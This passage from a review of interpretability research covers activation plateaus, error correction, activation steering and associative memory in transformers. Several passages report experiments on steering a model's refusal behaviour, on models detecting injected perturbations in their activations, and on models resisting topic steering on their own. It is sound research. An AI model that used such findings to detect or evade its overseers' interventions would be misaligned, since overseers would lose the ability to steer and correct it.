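Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but a simpler explanation is that many of them may separate different tokens. In their examples, the pairs of passages with the straightest curves ended in the same token even when the passages had nothing else in common, and the pairs with the steepest jumps ended in different tokens. After one layer, an activation also still depends heavily on the token's own embedding.

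### Feed-forward layers produce the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus mainly to the feed-forward layers, and Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues observed the same in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). In GPT-2 large, fixing every attention output at its average over all the mixtures leaves the plateaus mostly intact, but doing the same to the feed-forward outputs removes them. The plateaus also become flatter, and the jump steeper, with each layer between the mixture and the measurement.

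A simple calculation shows how mild effects in single layers can add up. Suppose each layer turns a mixture with a share $x$ of $B$ into one with the share

$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

A share of 0.3 then becomes 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04 over three layers, while a share of 0.7 moves towards 1 in the same way. The slope of $g$ at the midpoint is only 1.5, but over ten layers it compounds to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If real layers all applied $g$, $A$ and $B$ would be attractors and the midpoint would be the boundary between their basins.

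### Does a displaced activation return?

A flat output curve doesn't show what happens to the activation between the layer where it is changed and the output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tried to track this directly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which activations from all layers vary most. They chose points on a grid in the plane of these directions, turned each point back into a full activation, and used it to replace the original at a chosen layer. For one short prompt, they followed the result through the next six layers.

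Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back fairly close to their normal path. Those moved at layer 0 varied widely and often ended far away, and those moved at layer 31 did so even more. A shorter conference version instead describes a pull towards the original position at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers, and calls the result preliminary. Layer 7 is the only layer where both versions report a return.

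A projection onto a plane can also rule out a return more reliably than it can confirm one. Projecting never increases the distance between two points, so activations that stay apart in the plane are at least as far apart in the full space. But activations that meet in the plane can still differ in the other 4,094 dimensions. In this experiment, the displaced activation starts out different from the original in those dimensions, because the method sets them all to their average values, which erases most of what the activation contained. Activations from many texts follow a similar path through the plane, so a displaced activation could rejoin that path without recovering anything specific to its prompt.

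*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured recovery in all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "origami", to the tokens of one sentence. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed activations returned towards 1, and the component along the added vector shrank roughly exponentially.

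The cosine alone would be weak evidence of correction, because activations in the residual stream grow with depth. If an activation has length 10 and the push adds a difference of length 5 at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.89. If the activation later grows to length 50 and the difference stays at 5, the cosine rises to 0.995, even though no layer has removed any of the difference. The shrinking component is better evidence, but some of the difference may have moved into other directions or to other tokens.

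A push can have little effect on a model's ordinary answers and still leave traces that the model can use. When Hahami and colleagues changed the activations for one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This worked only for changes in the early layers. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) similarly found levels of noise at which models could still answer simple questions about sentences and also tell which sentence was noisy.

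*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) followed only the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next-token prediction. After a rotation turned this part almost fully away from its original direction, it returned to within 2° of that direction by the second-to-last layer in seven models. It was still 4° to 5° off in Mixtral and the larger GPT-OSS model. But later layers may simply write the prediction again, which would restore the direction without removing the disturbance.

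### Layers that cancel what the previous layer wrote

Later layers also correct earlier ones when nobody has disturbed the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the two vectors often pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. At that cosine, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart didn't show this opposition.

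Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer responds to the previous one by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it, and reducing it weakened that opposition. The correction is also selective. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest parts of the earlier contribution almost completely and amplified others by about half. The models learned this behavior during pretraining. In OLMo-7B it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

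Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a researcher who reads features from a single layer will find some that the next layer removes.

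This mechanism can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 and Phi models have plateaus but don't show the cancellation. Removing part of a layer's normal output also differs from removing a perturbation that no layer produced.

### Why superposition should need error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about how models store features. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is French", and many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. Using these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

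Superposition causes interference, because a layer that reads one feature with a dot product also picks up a little of every other active feature. If 25 other features are active, each with a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 to the one being read, the typical error is $\sqrt{25} \times 0.1 = 0.5$, half the strength of a real feature. The next layer then computes with these errors and adds its own. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that accumulating errors had limited an earlier construction to a single layer.

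*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) overcame this limit by adding layers that correct errors. These alternate with layers that compute, according to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Hänni, Mendel and colleagues prove that a network of width $d$ can then imitate a deep logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$. The proof applies to features that are either on or off, with only a few on at a time.

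Heimersheim and Mendel picture error correction as the model suppressing any feature below a threshold. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below its threshold, so the output barely changes. A perturbation along one feature is concentrated in that feature, so it crosses the threshold at a smaller size.

### Measuring whether feature directions are special

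*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) measures these plateaus by rotating an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recording how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. It takes the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance passes a threshold. To set the threshold for a pair of directions, the paper finds the maximum distance each direction can produce alone and takes half the smaller maximum.

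It isn't enough for a feature direction to have a small plateau-breaking angle, because a direction can be sensitive for many reasons. The theory also predicts that a mixture of two features must be pushed further than either feature alone. Let $\varphi$ be the mixing angle, which is 0° for the first direction alone, 90° for the second alone and 45° for an even mixture. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions and $\alpha$ is that of the mixture, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the exponent $p$ in

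$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

The curve is called a superellipse. At $p = 2$ it is an ordinary ellipse, and mixtures are no harder to push through than the pure directions after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. As $p$ grows, the curve bulges towards a rectangle, in which each direction has an independent threshold.

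An exponent of 2 wouldn't be enough for superposition, because the response would then be a quadratic form. A quadratic form has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't favour more features than dimensions over everything else.

To see how large the effect is, take two equally sensitive directions and an even mixture. Both terms in the equation are then equal, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

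$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

At $p = 2.3$ the ratio is 1.046. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 31.5°.

The candidate features came from three methods. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. MELBO searches for directions that change a later layer as much as possible. In Gemma-2-9B the results were:

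| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 4.6% |
| SAE | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 0.3% |
| PCA | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | −0.5% |

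The differences between random texts are the strictest control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions and weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and different layers, thresholds and distance measures, the mean $p$ stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered $p$ from about 2.4 to 2.

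The true exponent may be higher, because a contrastive direction only approximates whatever feature the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a small artificial network that removes noise and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. Along its known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which means an even mixture needs 12% to 15% more push. Along directions with a cosine of only about 0.8 to the true features, $p$ fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models.

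In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for unknown features by looking for directions with a high $p$, but they found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. So far, the exponent can support a theory about known candidate features but can't replace a method for finding new ones.

### Four explanations of plateaus

Error correction isn't the only possible reason for a plateau. The main alternatives make different predictions:

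| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Error correction for features | Mixtures of features need a larger push than single features, and more so when more features share the same dimensions |
| General robustness from training | Plateaus surround common activations but have no special relation to features |
| Return to a surface on which normal activations lie | Pushes off the surface fade, while equally large pushes along it persist |
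| Saturation or normalisation | Plateaus disappear when a researcher replaces the part that saturates or normalises |

Normalisation alone is unlikely to explain the plateaus. A version of GPT-2 large without layer normalisation has almost the same plateaus, although it was fine-tuned from a model that had it. Untrained models also have hardly any plateaus, even though they have the same architecture as trained ones. Saturation in the final softmax can't be the whole explanation either, since plateaus also appear in activations before that step. Saturation inside the feed-forward layers remains plausible, but it may be the mechanism behind one of the other three explanations.

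General robustness explains why plateaus exist and why they sharpen with training, but in its simplest form it does not explain why $p$ should be higher for contrastive directions than for the controls.

The surface explanation is harder to rule out. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) states it formally and gives conditions under which disturbances at right angles to the surface shrink from layer to layer while those along it remain. It also explains that layers can't shrink all differences, because the model would then lose the information that distinguishes one text from another. The surface explanation also fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that artificial activations gradually come to behave like natural ones.

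A surface could even produce a $p$ above 2. Contrastive directions come from real differences between texts and may lie close to the surface, while an equal mixture of two of them may point away from it. The control with random texts only partly excludes this, because the average of 30 unrelated differences may not match the difference between any real pair of texts. A better test would compare mixtures that are common in text, such as "poor" and "female", with rare ones. Error correction predicts a $p$ above 2 for both, whereas the surface explanation predicts about 2 for the common ones.

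Researchers could test for error correction directly by training networks on tasks with known features and varying how many features share the same dimensions. In the artificial network, $p$ rose with the number of features per neuron. But that network was designed to remove noise, so the result shows that the measurement can detect error correction, not that language models perform it.

### Is a plateau an attractor?

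A plateau clearly passes the boundary test, since a large enough push abruptly changes the output. It also passes the convergence test within the layers measured, because different activations on one plateau lead to nearly the same late activation. The evidence on recovery is mixed. Llama removes much of a push along its original direction, but traces remain elsewhere, and if the surface explanation is right, some pushes never fade.

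No plateau in an ordinary transformer meets the requirement that the same rule be applied repeatedly, because each layer has its own weights. This is true even in GPT-2 large, where layers at every depth similarly sharpen the plateaus. Khona and Fiete's warning that one-way circuits can imitate attractors therefore applies here. Researchers who call a plateau a basin are using the word more loosely, for a set of activations that a given stretch of layers treats almost alike. Such a claim is incomplete without the layers where the activation is pushed and where the effect is measured, because the plateau gets flatter as the distance between them grows.

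## Steering as movement between basins

A map of the activation plateaus would show how far an activation has to move before the output changes. This could help with steering, where adding a vector to the activations changes the model's behaviour as intended only if the vector has the right strength.

### Why the strength is hard to choose

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse the most common recipe. To make a model write safer code, for example, a researcher averages the activations at one layer over many safe responses and subtracts the average over many unsafe ones. The difference is the steering vector $v$, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to each token's activation $h$:

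$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The added vector has no effect if its strength $\alpha$ is too small. When $\alpha$ is very large, the vector outweighs everything else in the activation. Because the model rescales its last activation before computing the logits, the output approaches a distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt.

To see what happens in between, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model with no layers after the push. There, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, and softmax rescales the results to sum to 1:

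$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

$M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. With three tokens, the probabilities change like this:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Token with $M = 0$ | Token with $M = 1$ | Token with $M = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
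| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

As steering strength increases, the second token first gains probability and then loses it to the third. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token has such a peak, and they observed these peaks in real language models. Where the peak falls depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. They also prove that even weak steering increases the model's overall prediction error, which near zero grows with the square of the strength.

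In a simplified model of steering, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases: it rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. This model can't have basins, because nothing moves the activation after the initial push. A sudden switch in behaviour at some steering strength is therefore not enough to show that an activation has crossed a boundary between basins.

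In a real model, later layers also respond to the steering push. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, and they suggest this helps explain why steering often needs extreme amplification.

### A circle through an activation

Finlayson and colleagues, a team from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, looked for the boundaries directly. They take an activation $x$ and a direction $u$ of length 1 at right angles to it, and draw a circle around the origin that passes through $x$:

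$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ rescaled to length 1. The circle starts at $x$, points along $u$ at 90° and reaches $-x$ at 180°. They tried straight lines first, but activations far out on a line are so long that the layers' updates, which normalisation keeps small, hardly vary.

They then run every point of the circle through a block $f$ of one or more layers, which gives a closed curve $\eta(\theta) = f(\gamma(\theta))$, and measure norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input, $\lVert\eta(\theta)\rVert / \lVert\gamma(\theta)\rVert$. Speed is $\lVert\dot\eta(\theta)\rVert$, the rate at which the output moves as the angle changes. The higher the speed at a point on the circle, the further apart the layers spread its neighbouring points.

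Finlayson and colleagues call a dip in the speed an attracting basin and a peak between two dips a barrier. If the layers changed nothing, the speed would equal $\lVert x \rVert$ all the way around, with no dips. In some experiments, they removed all context except the beginning-of-text token to isolate the effect of the feed-forward layers.

### Natural and synthetic activations

The team compared activations from real text with three kinds of synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The crudest have a realistic length but a random direction. The team made the shuffled ones by swapping each coordinate at random among real activations, which preserves every coordinate's mean and variance. The Gaussian ones are random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

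Natural activations lie in a region where the norm grows moderately, between regions where it grows much more. Shuffled and Gaussian activations also lie in such a region, but many layers reduce their norm. A layer can do this only if its update points partly against the activation, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. As these synthetic activations pass through more layers, their norm growth approaches the natural rate, which the team interprets as error correction.

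Norm growth at a single layer is enough to tell the two apart, if the layer is well chosen. The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Against Gaussian activations, which are harder to detect than shuffled ones, the best layers scored 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. Other layers scored as low as 0.555 in Llama and 0.478 in Qwen.

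Natural and synthetic activations differ when the circle passes through two activations and the curve passes through several layers, but the speed at a single layer doesn't separate them. Two natural activations usually have a barrier between them, while two synthetic ones share a single dip. A detector based on barrier height scored between 0.938 and 0.996 on 128 new pairs per model.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the layers actively keep natural activations apart. But the barriers may only separate different tokens, as with the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues mapped. Finlayson's team expects a more complicated picture for the same token in slightly different contexts. To be judged as detectors, these measurements also need to be compared with an ordinary classifier trained on the activations, and the team doesn't report that comparison.

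### Refusal and compliance

The team computed a refusal vector for Llama 3 8B Instruct to test whether steering moves activations between basins. The vector is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the token that ends the user's message. They then mapped how strongly the layers stretch the space around each token of a response.

When the model explained why the sky is blue, each token's activation lay in a dip, and many had a second, shallower dip in the refusal direction. When the model refused to explain how to poison someone, the activations lay in the dip on the refusal side, with a shallow one on the compliance side.

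Next they asked about the sky again, but moved the activation of the first response token to the speed minimum on the refusal side. The model refused this harmless request, and the activations of the following tokens also tended to lie on the refusal side, although only the first had been steered. Researchers normally steer refusal with a weaker push at every token, so a single push may be less intrusive. So far they have demonstrated this on only one harmless question, without a success rate or a comparison with equally strong pushes that miss the minimum.

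### Steering from English to Chinese

Languages with different scripts make a better test because a single token usually shows which language the model is writing. The team averaged the layer-16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. On a sphere through the Chinese and Greek directions, they found three dips, one containing each language's activations. The English region was the largest. The team takes this as a hint that English is the model's default and the other languages are branches.

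Along the line from English to Chinese there were usually two dips. Activations in one led to English tokens and activations in the other to Chinese tokens. A steering vector of fixed length might therefore fail because it stops short of the second dip or overshoots it. The adaptive method chooses the strength separately for each activation:

1. Draw the circle through the activation in the steering direction, and measure the speed through the next few layers.
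2. Find the dip that contains the unsteered activation.
3. Look in the steering direction for the deepest other minimum, up to a maximum strength, and move the activation there.
4. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, don't steer, because the output is often Chinese already.
5. If there is no other minimum in either direction, use the best fixed strength. This happened in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

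The team calls the method parameter-free, although steps 3 and 5 need a maximum strength and a tuned fallback. They compared it with the plain difference between the two averages, with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia, and with an oracle that tries many strengths on each test activation and keeps the best. They tested on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table gives the share of cases in which the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

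| Strength | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Other pages: not Chinese | Other pages: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

On unfamiliar pages, the adaptive method produced about 157 fewer non-Chinese tokens per 10,000 than tuned steering, a 19% reduction. It also produced about 313 more Chinese tokens, a 4% gain. This closed roughly 40% of the gap between tuned steering and the oracle. On Wikipedia, where the team had tuned the fixed strength, the adaptive method closed only about 9% of the gap. The differences are statistically significant, but tuning the strength improved results much more than adapting it afterwards.

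This is still one of the few comparisons in this field between an intervention derived from a basin and a simpler method. However, it leaves out a baseline that would test whether the basins matter, which is to turn every activation by the same tuned angle, without searching for minima. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by 45°, but one of length 20 by only 27°. The adaptive method corrects for such differences, and so would a fixed angle. If a fixed angle did equally well, the basins would not be the reason for the gain.

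The test also covers only one pair of languages and one model, and it checks only the next token. A Chinese character counts as a success even if it makes no sense in the sentence, so we don't know whether the model would write better Chinese paragraphs this way. The method must run many points on a circle through several layers for every token, while ordinary steering only adds a vector.

### A dip in speed is not yet a basin

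These dips are basins in the strict sense only if the layers draw neighbouring activations closer together. If the layers moved two activations from 1 unit apart to 2 inside a dip, and from 1 to 6 at the barrier, the speed curve would still dip, even though the activations inside the dip had moved apart. The speed in a basin must therefore be below $\lVert x \rVert$, the value for layers that change nothing. If only directions matter, because the next layer rescales its input, the speed must instead be below the length of the output.

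Even then, the circle covers only one direction at a time, and an activation that is stable in that direction may be unstable in others. The language experiment also measured speed through just four layers. To demonstrate a finite-time attractor of the kind Farid calls for, researchers would have to move an activation within a dip, follow it for a stated number of layers, and show that it ends up closer to its unsteered path than it started.

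The slow change in synthetic activations is better evidence of attraction, because these activations come to behave more like natural ones. But they move towards natural activations in general. To explain steering as movement between basins, we would need to know that an activation pushed towards Chinese continues into the Chinese region by itself.

### One attractor for each concept

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Sotirios Chytas and Vikas Singh report that when Llama 3.1 8B reads questions about Harry Potter or Star Wars, those about the same fictional world have similar activations at layer 24, even if they share few words. They propose that the model's layers contract the activations towards one attractor set per concept.

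Their framework is the iterated function system, a finite collection of maps $f_1, \dots, f_N$ that all bring points closer together. Applying every map to a set $S$ and combining the results gives

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} f_i(S)$$

Repeating this step leads to the same final set, often a fractal, from any starting set. Chytas and Singh mostly use a single map per concept, $\phi(V) = MV + t$, where the matrix $M$ must shrink every vector. They choose $M$, $t$ and the number of repetitions to bring the layer-0 activations as close as possible to those at layer 24.

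A good fit can't confirm the hypothesis, because the procedure allows only contracting maps, and such maps can fit any tight cluster. With $M = 0$ and $t$ equal to the cluster's average, the map sends every starting point to the average in one step. The fitted map also differs between concepts, while the model uses the same layers for all of them. If those layers contracted all distances, questions about Harry Potter would also move closer to questions about Star Wars. So the contraction could hold, at most, within each concept's own region.

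Similar activations don't establish contraction either. If two activations of length 1 are at right angles, adding to each the same vector of length 3, at right angles to both, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9 but doesn't change the distance between them. A layer that detects Harry Potter and adds a "Harry Potter" vector to the residual stream would have this effect. For each set of concepts, Chytas and Singh use cosine similarity to choose the layer where the groups are most distinct, which was layer 24 for fictional worlds and layer 19 for programming languages. A strict attractor would also keep the activations in place afterwards, but later layers change them.

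Measurements of individual layers don't support contraction in general. *No Free Swap* (2026) estimated the largest factor by which each layer of GPT-2 Medium can stretch a small difference. The factor stayed below 1 for every test input only in layer 20. In Pythia-410M, the average factor in layers 13 to 23 was between 2.0 and 12.3. A layer can stretch some directions and still draw together the activations of one concept. These figures therefore don't rule out local contraction, but claims of it need direct evidence.

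*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that errors shrink relative to the activation from layer to layer. But it attributes this to growth of the residual stream, which doesn't require an attractor.

### What the concept averages can do

Chytas and Singh's interventions don't depend on the theory, because they use only average activations. To make a model "forget" invented authors, they average the activations for questions about each author and block any reply whose activation is too similar to one of these averages. To reduce toxic language, they subtract the average activation of toxic text at layer 16. They also generate training data by perturbing activations instead of raising the temperature, and measure how well small models learn from that data.

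The table compares these methods with strong alternatives. ECO trains a classifier to recognise questions about the authors and then corrupts the prompt's embeddings. ICV builds a steering vector from pairs of toxic and polite sentences.

| Task | Measure | Alternative | Concept average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting authors, smallest set | Overlap with the true answers (lower is better) | ECO: 3.32 | 0.48 |
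| Forgetting authors, largest set | Same | ECO: 6.94 | 19.54 |
| Rewriting toxic text | Toxicity (lower is better) | ICV: 39.54 | 37.66 |
| Rewriting toxic text | Text-quality score (higher is better) | ICV: 65.97 | 61.27 |
| Yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Accuracy after training on generated data | Temperature: 64.16% | 69.28% |
| News topics, GPT-Neo-1.3B | Same | Temperature: 50.96% | 72.06% |

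Blocking replies hardly affected the model's other answers: its utility score on the largest set was 61.34, compared with 62.67 for the unmodified model. These are good results for methods that need no training, although ECO is clearly better when there are many authors to forget. In the news test, accuracy with temperature sampling varied by about 19 points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

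The averages also did better in three other tests. Adding the average activation of a programming language made the model translate code into that language without instructions, and an AI judge preferred the results to those of ordinary difference-of-means steering. When two models described images, adding the activation from the first generated token at every later step reduced the number of invented objects. In the third test, the share of generated statements about 35 famous people that were true rose by about 20 percentage points.

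An arithmetic experiment comes closest to testing for separate basins. Chytas and Singh gave the model a number without instructions and added an average activation for an operation such as "subtract 2". On three-digit numbers, the model answered 19% correctly with the average over all examples, 27% with the average over two-digit examples, and 43% with the average over three-digit examples. They suggest that the average over all examples lands between attractors, as we would expect if each digit count had its own basin. But averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector, so the average over all examples may have steered more weakly. Rescaling all the averages to the same length would distinguish these explanations.

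### Recovery in the written text

A model can also return to its topic while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and added an SAE direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions, it began by discussing standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation.

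McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average, and used another model to find restarts and score each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved its score in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, because weaker steering didn't derail the model and stronger steering made it incoherent.

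In one test of what triggers a restart, an unsteered model was given the beginning of an off-topic response and left to continue it. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't have to detect the added vector.

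A second experiment examined why the model then stays on topic. Steered continuations scored 8.7 without any earlier text and 30.4 after on-topic text of matching length, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The team did not determine whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance. Selection may also contribute, because the paper defines these 447 episodes as ones in which the second attempt was better, whereas nobody selected the matched continuations for quality.

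Some evidence suggests that particular features contribute to restarts. Removing 26 SAE features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic text lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity didn't lower it. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 31.7%.

This recovery takes many tokens and depends on the model reading what it has already written, whereas the error correction that Finlayson and colleagues describe happens across layers, within the computation of a single token. The recovery is weak evidence for an attractor on the token axis. The model recovered in only a small minority of responses, and the steering never stopped, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens after a brief disturbance.

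Researchers can test for recovery through layers by keeping the text fixed and following the disturbed activation of one token. They can test for recovery through text by giving the same words to an unsteered model, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The refusal experiment needs this second control because the model had begun to write a refusal after one steered token, and those words alone might have put the later activations on the refusal side. If an unsteered model given the same opening words shows the same pattern, the refusal persists because of the text, and the basin explains only how it began.

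## Memorised facts as associations stored in weights

If the context doesn't give the capital of France but a model still names it, the answer must come from the model's weights. A weight matrix can act as an associative memory for such facts, but this kind of memory recalls an answer in a single step and has no attractors.

### A matrix that stores pairs

To store a pair, multiply every entry of the answer's vector by every entry of the cue's vector. The resulting matrix is the outer product of the two vectors. To store $N$ pairs, add up their outer products:

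$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i e_i^{T}$$

Here $e_i$ is a cue and $u_i$ its answer. Multiplying $W$ by a cue of length 1 gives

$$W e_j = u_j + \sum_{i\neq j} (e_i\cdot e_j)\, u_i$$

which is the right answer plus interference. Every other stored answer appears in the result in proportion to the overlap between its cue and the one in use.

Suppose the cue for France is (1, 0) and the cue for Italy is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. In a separate space for answers, Paris is (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1). The matrix is then

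$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

France gives (1, 0.6) and Italy gives (0.6, 1). In both cases the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0.6. If the cues were at right angles, the wrong answer would score 0.

Hopfield's network also adds up outer products, but it pairs each pattern with itself, so its output can serve as the next cue. Here, as in an ordinary attention head, the output can't. The single step doesn't repair a damaged cue either. Moving the cue for France 30% of the way towards Italy gives (0.88, 0.24), and Paris still scores higher than Rome, but by less (0.88 to 0.72). Picking the highest score divides the cues into two regions, with a boundary halfway between the two countries, but these regions aren't basins because nothing moves within them.

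Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculate how many pairs a weight matrix can store. Random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each stored pair adds the product of two such overlaps, about $1/d$ with a random sign, to a wrong answer's score. $N$ of these add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays below the right answer's score of 1 while $N$ is below $d^2$. The matrix has $d^2$ entries, so its capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor.

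With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, a typical wrong answer scores about 0.1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets about 0.4. If all cues had to be at right angles, only 1,000 pairs could be stored. The result assumes that no two cues share an answer. If many do, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about $d$.

### How training writes the pairs

Nobody adds outer products to a language model by hand, but gradient descent does something similar. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, consider one matrix between fixed embeddings, trained to predict the next token. Each training step changes it by

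$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_{z} p(z) \sum_{k} \big(p(k|z) - \hat{p}(k|z)\big)\, u_k e_z^{T}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p(z)$ is how often cue $z$ occurs, $p(k|z)$ is how often token $k$ follows it, and $\hat{p}(k|z)$ is the model's prediction. If "Paris" always follows a cue but the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the step adds the outer product for Paris with a weight of 0.75. It also subtracts the outer products for the wrong answers, in proportion to their probabilities. The changes shrink as the prediction improves, and frequent cues get larger ones.

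The formula is useful because it predicts which pairs get large weights. Writing the trained matrix as a weighted sum of outer products isn't informative by itself, because almost any matrix can be written that way once there are more tokens than dimensions.

Bietti and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of characters. For most characters, the probabilities of the next character were fixed, but a few characters had a successor that changed from one sequence to the next. The model learned the fixed probabilities first and later developed an induction head to predict the changing successors. The matrices that produce the output learned their associations before the attention layers learned which positions to attend to.

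A single matrix also can't store an answer that belongs only to a combination of two cues, because its output for the sum of two vectors is the sum of its outputs for each. Most facts depend on such a combination. For example, neither "France" nor "capital" alone determines "Paris".

### Facts with a subject and a relation

Nichani and colleagues study this case with an artificial task. A subject and a relation appear at random places among meaningless tokens, and a transformer with one layer must give the answer for that combination. They construct two solutions:

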